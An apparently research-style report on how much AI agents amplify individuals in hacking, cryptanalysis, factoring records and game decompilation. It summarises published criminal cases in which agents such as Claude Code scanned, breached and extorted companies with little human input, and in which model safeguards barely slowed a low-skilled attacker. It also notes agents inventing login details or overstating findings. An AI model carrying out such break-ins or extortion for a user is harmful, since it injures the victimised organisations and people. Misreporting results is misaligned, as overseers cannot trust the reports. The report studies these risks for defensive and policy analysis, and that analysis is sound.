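Tests like these don't measure uplift, because they don't involve a user or compare the results with what that person could do without the model. An expert who could do a task anyway gains little from a model that can also do it. People can also get less from a model than it achieves alone, as novices did on some of the biology tests. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, the best agent would have come second among the human teams after running for about four hours, at a cost of around $95. Most participants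 did much worse even though they had access to the same model, but they used it through a chat assistant, while the agent had its own tools. The penetration testers, by contrast, got further into the network than the agent did by itself.

Tests of models working without human help matter more as agents improve. If an agent can finish the job from one plain instruction, a novice with access to it could expect a similar success rate, as long as the agent doesn't refuse.

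AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports how well a model could hack on its own. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could solve any tasks at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

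Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, both of which an attacker needs to do. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index to measure progress, mainly in exploiting flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

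The improvement in finding flaws is harder to judge. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

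### What a good trial would need

A good uplift trial would randomly assign both beginners and experts to work with or without a current agent, and would run the agent alone many times on the same targets. It would use realistic networks with people defending them, and would measure how far participants got as well as how many flaws they found. Nobody has run a trial with all these features. RAND's trial had beginners and a proper control group, but it used chatbots and ran the agents only afterwards. Yu and colleagues used an agent and also tested it alone, but only once, and they had no beginners. Neither trial had active defenders.

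These experiments also need many participants. Suppose 30% of novices complete a task without AI and 48% with it. A trial would need about 220 novices to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If AI raised technical users' completion rate by only 5 percentage points, showing that novices gain more would take about 1,800 people, because the 13-point difference between the gains is smaller and its estimate combines the uncertainty from four groups instead of two. Having each person work both with and without AI, as Basque and colleagues did, would reduce the number of people needed.

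Models are also getting better at hacking quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking task that models complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would have almost quadrupled between September 2025, when RAND's trial began, and the following May, when its results came out.

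## Research and software results by individuals using AI

Experiments usually rely on tasks that somebody has already solved, because researchers need to be able to score the results. They can show AI bringing people up to a level that others have reached, but they provide little evidence about whether it can take one person beyond that level. The best evidence on that question is what individuals have produced with AI. In 2026, single researchers used AI to weaken a proposed security standard and to break records for factoring large numbers, and hobbyists used it to rebuild the source code of commercial video games.

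Four questions help to tell whether AI amplified the person in such a case or did something beyond human ability itself:

- Did the result go beyond what any person or team had done?
- Who supplied the decisive idea?
- Would a less skilled user of the same AI have got the same result?
- Could a computer check the result automatically?

The less a new result depends on the user's ideas and skill, the closer it comes to superhuman capability. Automatic checking lets people rely on work they could not judge themselves.

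### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature shows that a message or file came from its supposed sender. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked for new ones that would resist such an attack. One candidate was HAWK, designed by an international team that included Léo Ducas and others in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

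Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's researchers found a serious cryptographic weakness while working with Claude Mythos Preview. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours, and using the model cost about $100,000.

The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science and did not specialise in lattice-based cryptography, the branch that HAWK belongs to. Anthropic describes the researcher's guidance as occasional and nontechnical. It was project management, such as advising Claude on how to keep track of ideas or which software libraries to use for checking calculations. Choosing a library takes some technical knowledge, so "nontechnical" may be slightly overstated.

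Claude did most of the rest. Several agents worked together, reading published research, working through arguments and running computations with mathematical software. Two of them investigated the idea that proved decisive. One dismissed it too early, but the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. Claude then built a program to test the complete attack, and the test convinced the researcher that the attack was correct.

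Claude found a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would make an attack possible, but they had not settled whether anyone could find it.

The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the estimated work to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, and no product used HAWK. But restoring the original security would require doubling the key size, which would remove many of HAWK's advantages over its competitors. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the result on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

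Human reviewers might have been able to find the weakness in HAWK, even though two years of review missed it. Cryptographers often discover serious flaws late. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Nobody has published how many hours specialists spent on the part of HAWK that failed, and it may not have been many. Still, a non-specialist using Claude took about a week to find what the specialists reviewing the scheme had not.

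### Improving on experts in a crowded field

Anthropic's other main result is a harder test, because cryptographers have studied AES more than almost any other target. AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind. The full cipher in this case scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers regularly attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin it has. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still completely impractical and doesn't threaten the full cipher, but it improves on a long line of expert papers.

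A second Anthropic researcher built the software that let Claude propose ideas and test them. At first Claude would not take the problem seriously, because it thought nobody could improve on the existing attacks. The researcher replied that models tend to give up on problems they think are impossible, and Claude rewrote its own instructions to search for new ideas. When it made some progress on a six-round version, the researcher asked why it wasn't trying seven rounds.

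After that, the researcher sent only three substantive messages, telling Claude to stop looking for simple attacks, not to switch to a different cipher, and to aim for something worth publishing. None of the messages contained any cryptography. The key idea came a few days later, and Claude had written about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by the time it had refined the attack.

Similarly, in the penetration test described earlier, one participant's agent found a way into the network only after the participant told it to keep looking. A user can give this kind of help without expertise in the subject, as long as they don't believe the model's conclusion that nothing more is possible.

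Claude found the attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They and their colleagues spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check it and write it up. The attack needs too much computation for anyone to test it by running it, so a person had to follow the argument. The HAWK attack was far easier to verify because a computer could run it from start to finish.

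Independent researchers also have difficulty checking whether AI-generated results are real. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that an advanced unreleased model gave him surprising apparent results on questions that had interested him for years. He warns that such results may not be real. An expert can at least start checking them, but an amateur may have to ask an expert or another model.

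### Record factorisations

RSA, a widely used encryption system, works because it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but very hard to work out the primes from their product. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. Researchers still use the list to measure how large a number anyone can factor, and so how long encryption keys need to be.

Until 2026, the factoring record was RSA-250, a 250-digit number. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the work took about 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years, spread over tens of thousands of machines. According to SciTechDaily, the expert team behind it had also set the previous record and used free software developed by a French research group. In September 2026, two people beat the RSA-250 record within 16 days of each other.

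| Number | Who factored it | AI used | Computing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 (2020) | A team of specialists | None | About 2,700 core-years | A few months |
| RSA-260 (3 September 2026) | Eric Lu of Cognition, an AI company | Devin, Cognition's coding agent | About 13 GPU-years | About two weeks |
| RSA-896 (19 September 2026) | Stephen Weis of Anthropic | Claude | About 30 GPU-years | Ten days |

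A GPU (graphics processor) does many calculations at once, so GPU-years and core-years are not comparable. RSA-896, named for its length in bits, has 270 digits.

Neither result required new mathematics. A Slovak news item by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, summarises Lu's account. Lu used the established algorithm and a heavily modified version of the same free software. The Devin agents helped write and speed up the GPU code, tune its settings and organise the computation. By Lu's estimate, this made the most expensive stage about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known methods. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude did similar work for Weis, adapting existing factoring software to run on GPUs.

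These are engineering achievements, and specialists with enough time and GPUs could probably have managed them without AI. With AI, the person in charge no longer needed a team of programmers who understood both the algorithm and the hardware. It is less clear than in the HAWK case how much Lu and Weis contributed themselves, because nobody has published a comparable record of what each told the agents.

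A factorisation is much easier to check than to find, and the checker doesn't have to trust the person, the AI or the method that produced it. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors, and anyone can multiply them to confirm that they produce the right number. When Lu first announced the RSA-260 result, the only explanation was "good old paper and pencil", which Scientific American thought might be a joke, but one division was enough to confirm the answer.

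The records also don't put ordinary encryption at risk. RSA keys in current use have at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question, estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number with the same method would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896.

### Rebuilding video games

The work of video game hobbyists is less spectacular but closer to what ordinary people can do with AI. Companies normally sell a game as a finished program and don't release its source code, the version that programmers can read and edit. Decompiling means working backwards from the program to recreate that code. Fans do it to run old games on new machines, modify them, find glitches useful for speed-running, or preserve code that might otherwise disappear.

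In the strictest form, matching decompilation, the new code has to compile into an exact copy of the original program. Before capable AI agents, this took a group of active contributors years for a game of moderate size, according to the administrator of decomp.dev, who goes by Encounter. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* explains that the site dated from 2024 and showed how much of each game volunteers had finished. The progress bars were meant to keep people motivated when every fraction of a percent took real effort.

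On 15 October 2026 Encounter announced that the game decompilation site would close. Koebler (2026) describes the reasons in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could do work that used to take close collaboration between people with different skills, and Encounter could no longer tell which projects were led by people and which were mostly AI. Some people copied unfinished projects, had AI complete them and gave little back to the volunteers who had started them. Others rushed out barely working versions of a game while a community was still decompiling it properly. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also reports the complaint that "bad actors" were abusing open projects. McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some other decompilation communities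 had also given up by November.

Encounter says that anyone with an AI subscription can produce a version of a game that works at a basic level. For good results, Encounter says, AI speeds up the work considerably when it has the right guidance, human input and code reviews. Producing code that other people would want to use therefore still takes skill, although Koebler writes that AI now decompiles games trivially.

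Credit is also hard to divide between AI and earlier human work. When someone uses AI to finish a project that volunteers have worked on for years, the last stage may be quick because the volunteers have already solved the hardest problems and built the tools. The total saving in labour is probably very large, but the evidence is testimony from people in the hobby, since nobody has timed work on similar games with and without AI.

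A computer can easily confirm an exact match, which makes the task unusually well suited to agents. An agent can write code, compare the result with the original program and try again without a person reading any of it. But the comparison shows only that the code behaves correctly, not that it is readable or well organised. People with less skill can produce code that passes this check, but they struggle more with readability and organisation.

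People are also using AI to copy commercial software. Koebler reports that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe's design programs and Microsoft Office appeared within a few days in October. Small game developers say that people regularly copy their games too, sometimes without looking at the original code. These cases show that AI can do much of the programming, but not that it can decide what to build, because a clone's maker has a finished product to imitate.

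### Whose achievement it was

The cases give different answers to the four questions.

| Case | Beyond earlier human results? | Source of the decisive idea | Would a less skilled user have succeeded? | Automatic check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Yes, but it's unclear how hard people had looked | Claude, building on a human proof | Unknown, though the user was not a specialist | Yes |
| Seven-round AES | Yes, in a heavily studied area | Claude | Perhaps, but without knowing that the answer was right | No |
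| RSA-260 and RSA-896 | Yes in size, no in method | Earlier mathematicians | Unknown | Yes |
| Video games | No, but with much less labour | Mostly the methods and tools of earlier hobbyists | Yes for a rough version, less so for good code | Yes for an exact match, no for quality |

The AES result comes closest to superhuman capability as defined earlier. Experts had worked on the problem for years, the user supplied no technical ideas, and the model found an improvement. HAWK is a similar but less certain case, because a specialist might have found the weakness with another month of searching. The factorisations and the games are better described as amplification, because AI did the work of applying methods people already understood.

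Nobody has tested directly whether the user's skill mattered in the HAWK case. In some of the biology studies, novices using AI did no better than the model working alone. Anthropic has not reported a run on HAWK without human guidance, or one guided by a person without scientific training. A proper test would give the same model and budget to several people with different backgrounds. Ten runs at $100,000 each would cost about $1 million. The test would also need a new target, because the answer for HAWK is now public and a model could look it up.

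### What carries over to an ordinary person

The people behind the records and the cryptographic attacks worked alone only in a limited sense. The HAWK researcher used a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, ran it on software built for teams of agents, and had an employer that could consult outside academics about the result. According to Ivezic, Weis used idle GPUs. The calculation took 30 GPU-years of computing in ten days, which requires about 1,100 GPUs running continuously. Lu also used spare capacity, and estimated that the computing would have cost about $414,000 at market prices. At the same price per GPU, Weis's calculation would have cost roughly $900,000.

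Green, a professional cryptographer, mentions having neither Mythos nor $100,000 to spend, and most amateurs are even less likely to have either. The published costs are also for successful attempts. If a model finds a publishable weakness in one target out of five, and each attempt costs $100,000, a discovery costs $500,000 on average.

Some of these barriers will last longer than others. More people tend to gain access to a given level of ability as companies release newer models. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Fable 5, which the public could use, had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. The price of a discovery could also fall, and many individuals could afford a tenth of the HAWK figure. A price of $100,000 would not have stopped a group with money like Aum Shinrikyo, which was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons.

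Quick and reliable checking is harder to get, because it depends more on the subject than on the model. Suppose that one in a thousand of an agent's ideas works. If a computer can test each idea in a minute, the agent will find a good one in about 17 hours on average, even if its user understands none of them. If each test takes a week in a laboratory, the same search takes about 19 years. In practice people would choose their experiments more carefully, but the agents tested on real laboratory decisions were bad at making such choices.

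Success in mathematics and programming is therefore a poor guide to what AI will let one person do in biology. It is a better guide to hacking, because a program either gets access or doesn't, and an attacker doesn't need to understand why something worked. In Anthropic's later experiments, for example, Mythos Preview found a practical attack on a weakened version of another cipher, LEA. Anthropic was quickly confident in it because a desktop computer could recover a randomly chosen key within hours, though the company's researchers were still trying to work out exactly how well the attack performed.

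A criminal also needs less originality than a scientist, because a criminal's method only has to work on one badly protected target and doesn't have to be new to everybody, as a discovery like the one about HAWK does. The cost of finding a new weakness in a well-studied cipher is therefore a poor guide to the cost of breaking into an ordinary company. In the RAND challenges described earlier, which had known solutions, an agent solved every task for less than $20 in total.

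## Investigated break-ins by individuals using AI agents

The hacking experiments used volunteers and purpose-built targets. Since August 2025, investigators have also published detailed accounts of people who used AI agents to commit crimes. Most of them worked alone or in very small groups, and some had little technical skill. The accounts are good evidence of how many organisations an attacker broke into, but contain much less about what the attacker gained.

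### How much of the work the agents did

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

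Claude searched for poorly protected systems, helped a criminal break into them and sorted the stolen data. It also read victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher. The criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods, which suggests some earlier knowledge of hacking. But Claude made many of the decisions, including which data to take. Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could have the impact of a whole criminal team, but did not report what the campaign cost or whether any victims paid.

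A 2026 case reveals more about how little an attacker needs to know. In June, security researchers at OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The attacker had put Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's entire working folder and passed it to the researchers. The folder held more than 1,000 agent sessions, with the attacker's instructions and the models' reasoning, and evidence of breaches at 14 or more companies.

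The attacker often typed only a vague order, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. Claude then researched the target, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected the data. The models' safeguards hardly slowed him down, and OALABS counted only nine policy violations from Claude and one from Codex across all the sessions. Both models were at least a generation behind the best available.

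He was careless about hiding his identity while using the agents. He once asked Claude to help with his CV, which gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Addis Ababa.

By October 2026 an attacker could leave even more of the work to AI agents. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the cybersecurity company NorForge, searched the internet for control panels that criminals had left open to anyone and found some for Cairn, an open-source platform that coordinates AI agents. Through them he watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents attack shopping websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reports that the agents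 broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies and that the hacker did almost none of the work.

The hacker's instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, according to the fuller text of the Reuters story in Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). In one case, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they looked for related systems and broke into one after hours of trial and error. The agents switched targets themselves, whereas in the controlled penetration test described earlier, the human often moved a stalled agent to a different target. Fagerland, who has worked in cybersecurity for nearly 30 years, was impressed by some of what the agents did.

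It is less certain that the attacker was one person. Fagerland's own account, *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), calls the actor a group and links it to 14 panels. It also describes an automated system that gave the agents their targets after software had checked that each site was a working shop. Somebody had to set up this system, so the claim that the hacker did almost nothing applies to the break-ins but not to the preparation.

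### What a break-in cost

The October case is the only one with enough figures to calculate a success rate. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and got into more than 100, or roughly one in 12. Fagerland estimated the AI cost about $5,000, or about $4 per attempt and $50 per successful break-in.

Successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours. A hundred of them would take 2,300 hours, more than a year's work for one person at 40 hours a week. The campaign had been running for three weeks, so the agents must have been working on at least four or five sites at once, on average. If failed attempts took as long, the average was about 55 sites.

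Some of the successes may not be real. Several companies acknowledged an incident or said they were investigating one, but most of the others did not reply to Reuters, so the evidence for those break-ins is mainly the agents' own records. These records can be wrong. In the penetration test, experts rejected about a quarter of the weaknesses that people working with AI reported. If a quarter of the hacker's 100 break-ins were also mistaken, the success rate would be about 6% and the cost per break-in about $67, which almost anyone could still afford.

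Other attackers paid nothing for their AI. The attacker in the OALABS case used a Claude installation stolen from a software developer, and his folder contained more stolen copies, which suggests that he routinely took over other people's agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a French-speaking political activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys. Criminals connected with ShinyHunters, a collective known for large data thefts, switched to running their attacks through a victim's AI account once they had broken in.

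The price of AI is therefore much less of a barrier to this kind of crime than to research like the attack on HAWK.

### What the attackers gained

There is little evidence that people who break into systems this way profit from it. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign against network security devices that involved more machines than any of the other cases. Security staff at Amazon, which owns the cloud computing business AWS, traced the campaign to a Russian-speaking individual or small group.

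| Attacker | Scale | Time | Cost of the AI | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extortionist (2025) | At least 17 organisations | About a month | Not reported | Stolen data and ransom demands, but no reported payments |
| One person or a small group (early 2026) | Over 600 devices in more than 55 countries | Under six weeks | Not reported | Complete sets of login details from several organisations, but no reported ransom attack |
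| One low-skilled attacker (2026) | At least 14 companies | Not reported | Used other people's installations | Stolen data, but no confirmed income |
| One political activist (spring 2026) | At least four websites | About a month | Used stolen access keys | About 140,000 records, some with people's political opinions |
| One hacker or a group (autumn 2026) | Over 100 of more than 1,200 sites | About three weeks | About $5,000 | Access to websites, with data theft not established |

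The OALABS attacker tried to make money from his break-ins. He had Claude rank his victims by how much their data might bring in, and used Codex to research how criminals sell access to companies. HEAL Security reports that he also took an encrypted wallet file from a server holding close to 70 bitcoin and used machines he had already broken into to try to recover its password. According to Help Net Security, nothing in the logs confirmed that he had sold any data or stolen any funds.

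The agents did the technical work, but making money from a break-in also requires a buyer for the stolen data or an extortion victim who is willing to pay. An AI model can suggest ways to find either, but it can only guess what a company's files are worth until somebody pays.

In the October case, Claims Journal notes that Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken, if any. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said that the affected site was separate from its other systems and carried only product support information. Deere, which makes farm equipment, had found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive data. An outside supplier ran the site belonging to Cummins, an engine manufacturer. The hacker may have reached very little that mattered at these three companies. However, Snorre Fagerland thinks the attacker wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems in order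 to make money from it later. If so, the worst of the damage may not have happened by October.

In September 2026, the security company Gambit Security documented a campaign in which attackers using AI agents breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. A month earlier, it had reported on Russian-speaking extortionists who used an AI coding tool to break into seven organisations. AI agents can clearly contribute to thefts that cause real losses, but it is unknown how often a person working alone makes money this way.

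### Does skill still matter?

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment company Cisco, collected the prompt logs of many attackers and concluded in August 2026 that their existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. In the OALABS and NorForge cases, by contrast, the attacker's skill seemed almost irrelevant.

One of the novices wanted a tool for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions. The person got a basic version of the tool from an AI model but understood little about how it worked, so had to go back to the model for every repair, and it gave less and less help. Another person, who had some security training but was a weaker programmer, had AI make about 1.9 million attempts to log in to a website, all of which failed.

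One team built a system of more than a dozen specialised agents and broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Cisco Talos also describes someone who knew a great deal about bulk email but little about programming. AI built this person's mailing system, and a large share of the later sessions went into fixing faults that the AI had introduced. The operator knew the business well enough to tell when the delivery figures were implausible, which a complete beginner probably could not have done.

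Anthropic has published figures that seem to contradict this. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The correlation between a person's technical skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score.

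The two findings concern different things. Guru and colleagues state that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. An account can score highly because its owner asked for dangerous help inside a victim's network and the model gave it, even if the attack then failed. Talos looked at how well people's projects worked. If novices and experts ask for equally alarming things, skill would correlate only weakly with risk scores, even though their results could be very different.

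The novices who did succeed most likely did so because their targets were easy. The AWS investigation supports this better than any of the others. The attacker got into hundreds of devices because their owners had left them reachable from the internet behind weak passwords. Amazon's investigators rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium. When a system was up to date or well defended, the attacker usually failed and moved on to another. In notes on one victim, the attacker admitted that the most important systems were well protected and offered no way in.

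A low success rate is enough for someone who does not care who the victim is. Suppose an agent gets into one site in 12, as in October, and each attempt is independent. After 50 different sites, the chance of at least one success is about 99%. Someone who wants to get into one particular company has a chance of about 8%, and trying again may not improve it much, because the defences will be the same.

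A small actor who wants money, or who wants to cause disruption anywhere at all, can break into whichever organisations are poorly secured, but one who wants to shut down a specific hospital or power company needs that organisation to be one of them.

The activist in Anthropic's September report fits the pattern less well, because that campaign used a previously undocumented flaw. But this person also built a scanning tool to find access keys and directed several agents at once, which suggests more ability than the OALABS attacker had, so the case fits what Talos found. Keeping software up to date protects an organisation only against flaws that somebody has already reported.

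The same report describes the clearest case of an attacker failing against a well-defended target. A Russian-speaking criminal stole access keys from a system that an AI vendor used for testing, and later used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in about four days. The criminal's stated goal was to obtain an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says more than a dozen different approaches failed, but it has an obvious interest in reporting this, and nobody outside the company can check.

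For most of the other cases, the explanation is still an inference. OALABS showed that a low-skilled attacker broke into 14 companies, but not how well those companies were protected. Some targets that are hard now will also likely become easy as models improve. In early 2026, the attacker Amazon investigated got stuck whenever conditions differed from the AI's plan. By October, agents could sometimes change the plan without being told, though they still failed on 11 of 12 sites.

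### A state-sponsored campaign for comparison

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for a few important decisions.

Several security researchers doubted this. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that other users could not. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let defenders check its account or look for the same attackers in their own networks. They also pointed out that few of the attacks had worked. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that Claude had sometimes invented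 login details or presented public information as a secret discovery.

Evidence from later cases partly addresses this criticism. OALABS and NorForge worked from records that did not come from Anthropic, and both found that agents carried out most of an attack after brief instructions. Their findings make the 2025 account more believable but cannot confirm the figure of 80% to 90%. That share also depends on how the work is measured. If people choose the targets and build the system while agents carry out thousands of small steps, the agents do nearly all of the work by number of actions but much less by importance.

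Guru and colleagues gave this group the highest possible risk score, yet it used only 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of attack methods. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number, and the median was 16. The group stood out because it had built a system that let Claude link one stage of an attack to the next. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, anyone could download free software that did much of the same, and the approach had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. Anthropic concluded that AI had removed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals.

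The evidence supports that conclusion more strongly for tools than for results. A state can choose a target and keep attacking it. The September report describes a Russian operation whose targets were mostly connected with Ukraine, and which focused particularly on military drones. The attackers copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, and spent several days studying stolen software from a drone's vision system to learn how the product worked and who supplied its parts. The financially motivated attackers in the table mostly targeted whatever they could get into. None is known to have chosen a well-defended organisation in advance and then reached what they wanted.

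States also have people who can use what they steal. An intelligence service has analysts who know what a drone's parts list is worth, while the OALABS attacker had to ask Claude what the data he stole might sell for.

### Which attackers end up in the reports

Careless attackers are heavily over-represented in this evidence. The OALABS attacker left his records on somebody else's server. The attacker Amazon investigated kept plans, stolen passwords and victims' details unencrypted on a publicly accessible machine. NorForge found its hacker through control panels that had no password. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos studied material hackers had accidentally exposed online.

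A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 careful and 50 careless people use agents to break into companies. If investigators find the records of one careless attacker in five but only one careful attacker in 100, they will find about ten careless attackers and probably no careful ones. Readers of their reports might conclude that AI mainly helps amateurs, even though half of the attackers were not amateurs.

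All the malicious panels Snorre Fagerland found seemed to belong to people who wanted money, but he assumes that state-sponsored hackers know how to secure their panels and so wouldn't have shown up in his search.

Cases that AI companies find themselves have different gaps. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude through its own services, but not what they do with an open-weight model on their own computers. It also chooses which cases to publish. In the September report, Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel ones it found. Misuse was less dramatic in its wider sample of 832 banned accounts, where 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software and only 6.5% used it to move between systems inside a victim's network.

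That sample is also limited, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Published reports rarely cover attackers who failed completely, so a list of published cases makes success look normal. The Talos logs include several failures, and the NorForge figures cover all of the hacker's attempts, so both are more informative than a count of victims. But someone who gave up after a week with an agent would probably not appear in either.

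The organisations behind the reports also have something to gain. Cisco, NorForge and AWS sell security products or services, and a frightening case is good advertising for them. Anthropic's incentives are more mixed. Its reports make it look vigilant and support its argument that AI is powerful enough to need safeguards, but in them it also discloses to customers and regulators that its product has helped criminals rob hospitals and charities, which a company would not normally publicise. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the figure of 17 organisations.

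Reuters provided the best independent check on any of these cases. It reviewed the hacker's activity, identified the victims and contacted them. Five businesses gave answers consistent with NorForge's account. This confirms that the campaign was real, but not that every break-in happened.

### What the attackers could have done without AI

Unlike a controlled trial, a criminal case has no comparison group, so nobody knows what these people would have managed without AI. Long before AI agents existed, criminals were using ready-made tools that needed little skill to scan the internet for weak passwords and steal from hundreds of organisations. Some of the attackers in the table might have done the same. Amazon's investigators judged that a campaign on that scale would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. Their judgement carries some weight because they see many attacks, but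 they did not measure how much difference AI made.

When the AI could not solve a problem, its user's own ability became visible. The attacker in the AWS case could not repair a failed attack or adapt when a victim's systems differed from the plan. The novice with the hijacked televisions could not fix the tool without the model's help. In both cases the person's unaided ability seems to have been low, so most of what worked must have come from AI or other people's ready-made tools.

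The same reasoning suggests that AI greatly increased what the OALABS attacker could do, since the attacker's instructions were too vague to have contributed much technical knowledge. It is less convincing for the extortionist, who gave Claude a detailed account of preferred methods and may have been able to carry out the same attacks more slowly without AI. In that case AI mainly saved time, but saving enough time to attack 17 organisations in a month could still turn a minor criminal into a major one.

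These cases can't be turned into a ratio like those from the controlled tests of hacking skill, because an investigator would need to find similar criminals who worked without AI and compare the number of victims each had in a month. Such criminals will be harder to find as the use of agents becomes normal.

### Whether attacks have increased overall

Published cases cannot show whether break-ins are becoming more common, because investigators may be looking harder. Counting the software flaws that attackers use would avoid some of this problem, but the count is easy to misread. In a hypothetical example, if researchers recorded 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next because AI helped find them, and attackers used 1% each year, the count would double from 500 to 1,000 even though the share of flaws used stayed the same.

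The steady percentage would be reassuring in one way. If AI let anyone turn a published flaw into a working attack, the percentage should have risen. A steady percentage would mean that attackers had left most of the extra flaws alone.

But if the total doubles and the share stays constant, the number of flaws attackers use also doubles, in this example from 500 in the first year to 1,000 in the second. Defenders would have to deal with twice as many dangerous flaws and pick them out from twice as many harmless ones.

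A percentage like this can also miss an increase in attacks by small actors. It counts a flaw once, whether attackers used it against one company or 10,000. If agents let one person attack 1,200 sites in three weeks through flaws already counted as in use, the percentage would not change. Attackers may also start using a flaw long after it is recorded, so the percentage for a recent year could still rise. Break-ins that rely on weak passwords don't involve a software flaw, so the campaign against 600 devices could have been ten times larger without affecting the percentage.

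A regular survey of victims would be a better measure. Insurers and the companies that clean up after break-ins learn about attacks because somebody suffered a loss, whether or not the attacker was careless. If they recorded how each attacker got in and how many other victims the same person had, they could show whether individuals were causing a growing share of the damage. They would still have trouble telling whether an attacker had used AI, because an agent's work can look much like a person's to the victim.

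## Propaganda, fraud and court filings by one operator

The attackers in the break-in cases needed at least one poorly defended target, but other kinds of harm require no break-in. Social media posts, emails and legal complaints are ordinary and usually lawful to write, but somebody has to read, check or answer them. AI lets one person write as much as an office once did, while the people who have to deal with it often work no faster than before.

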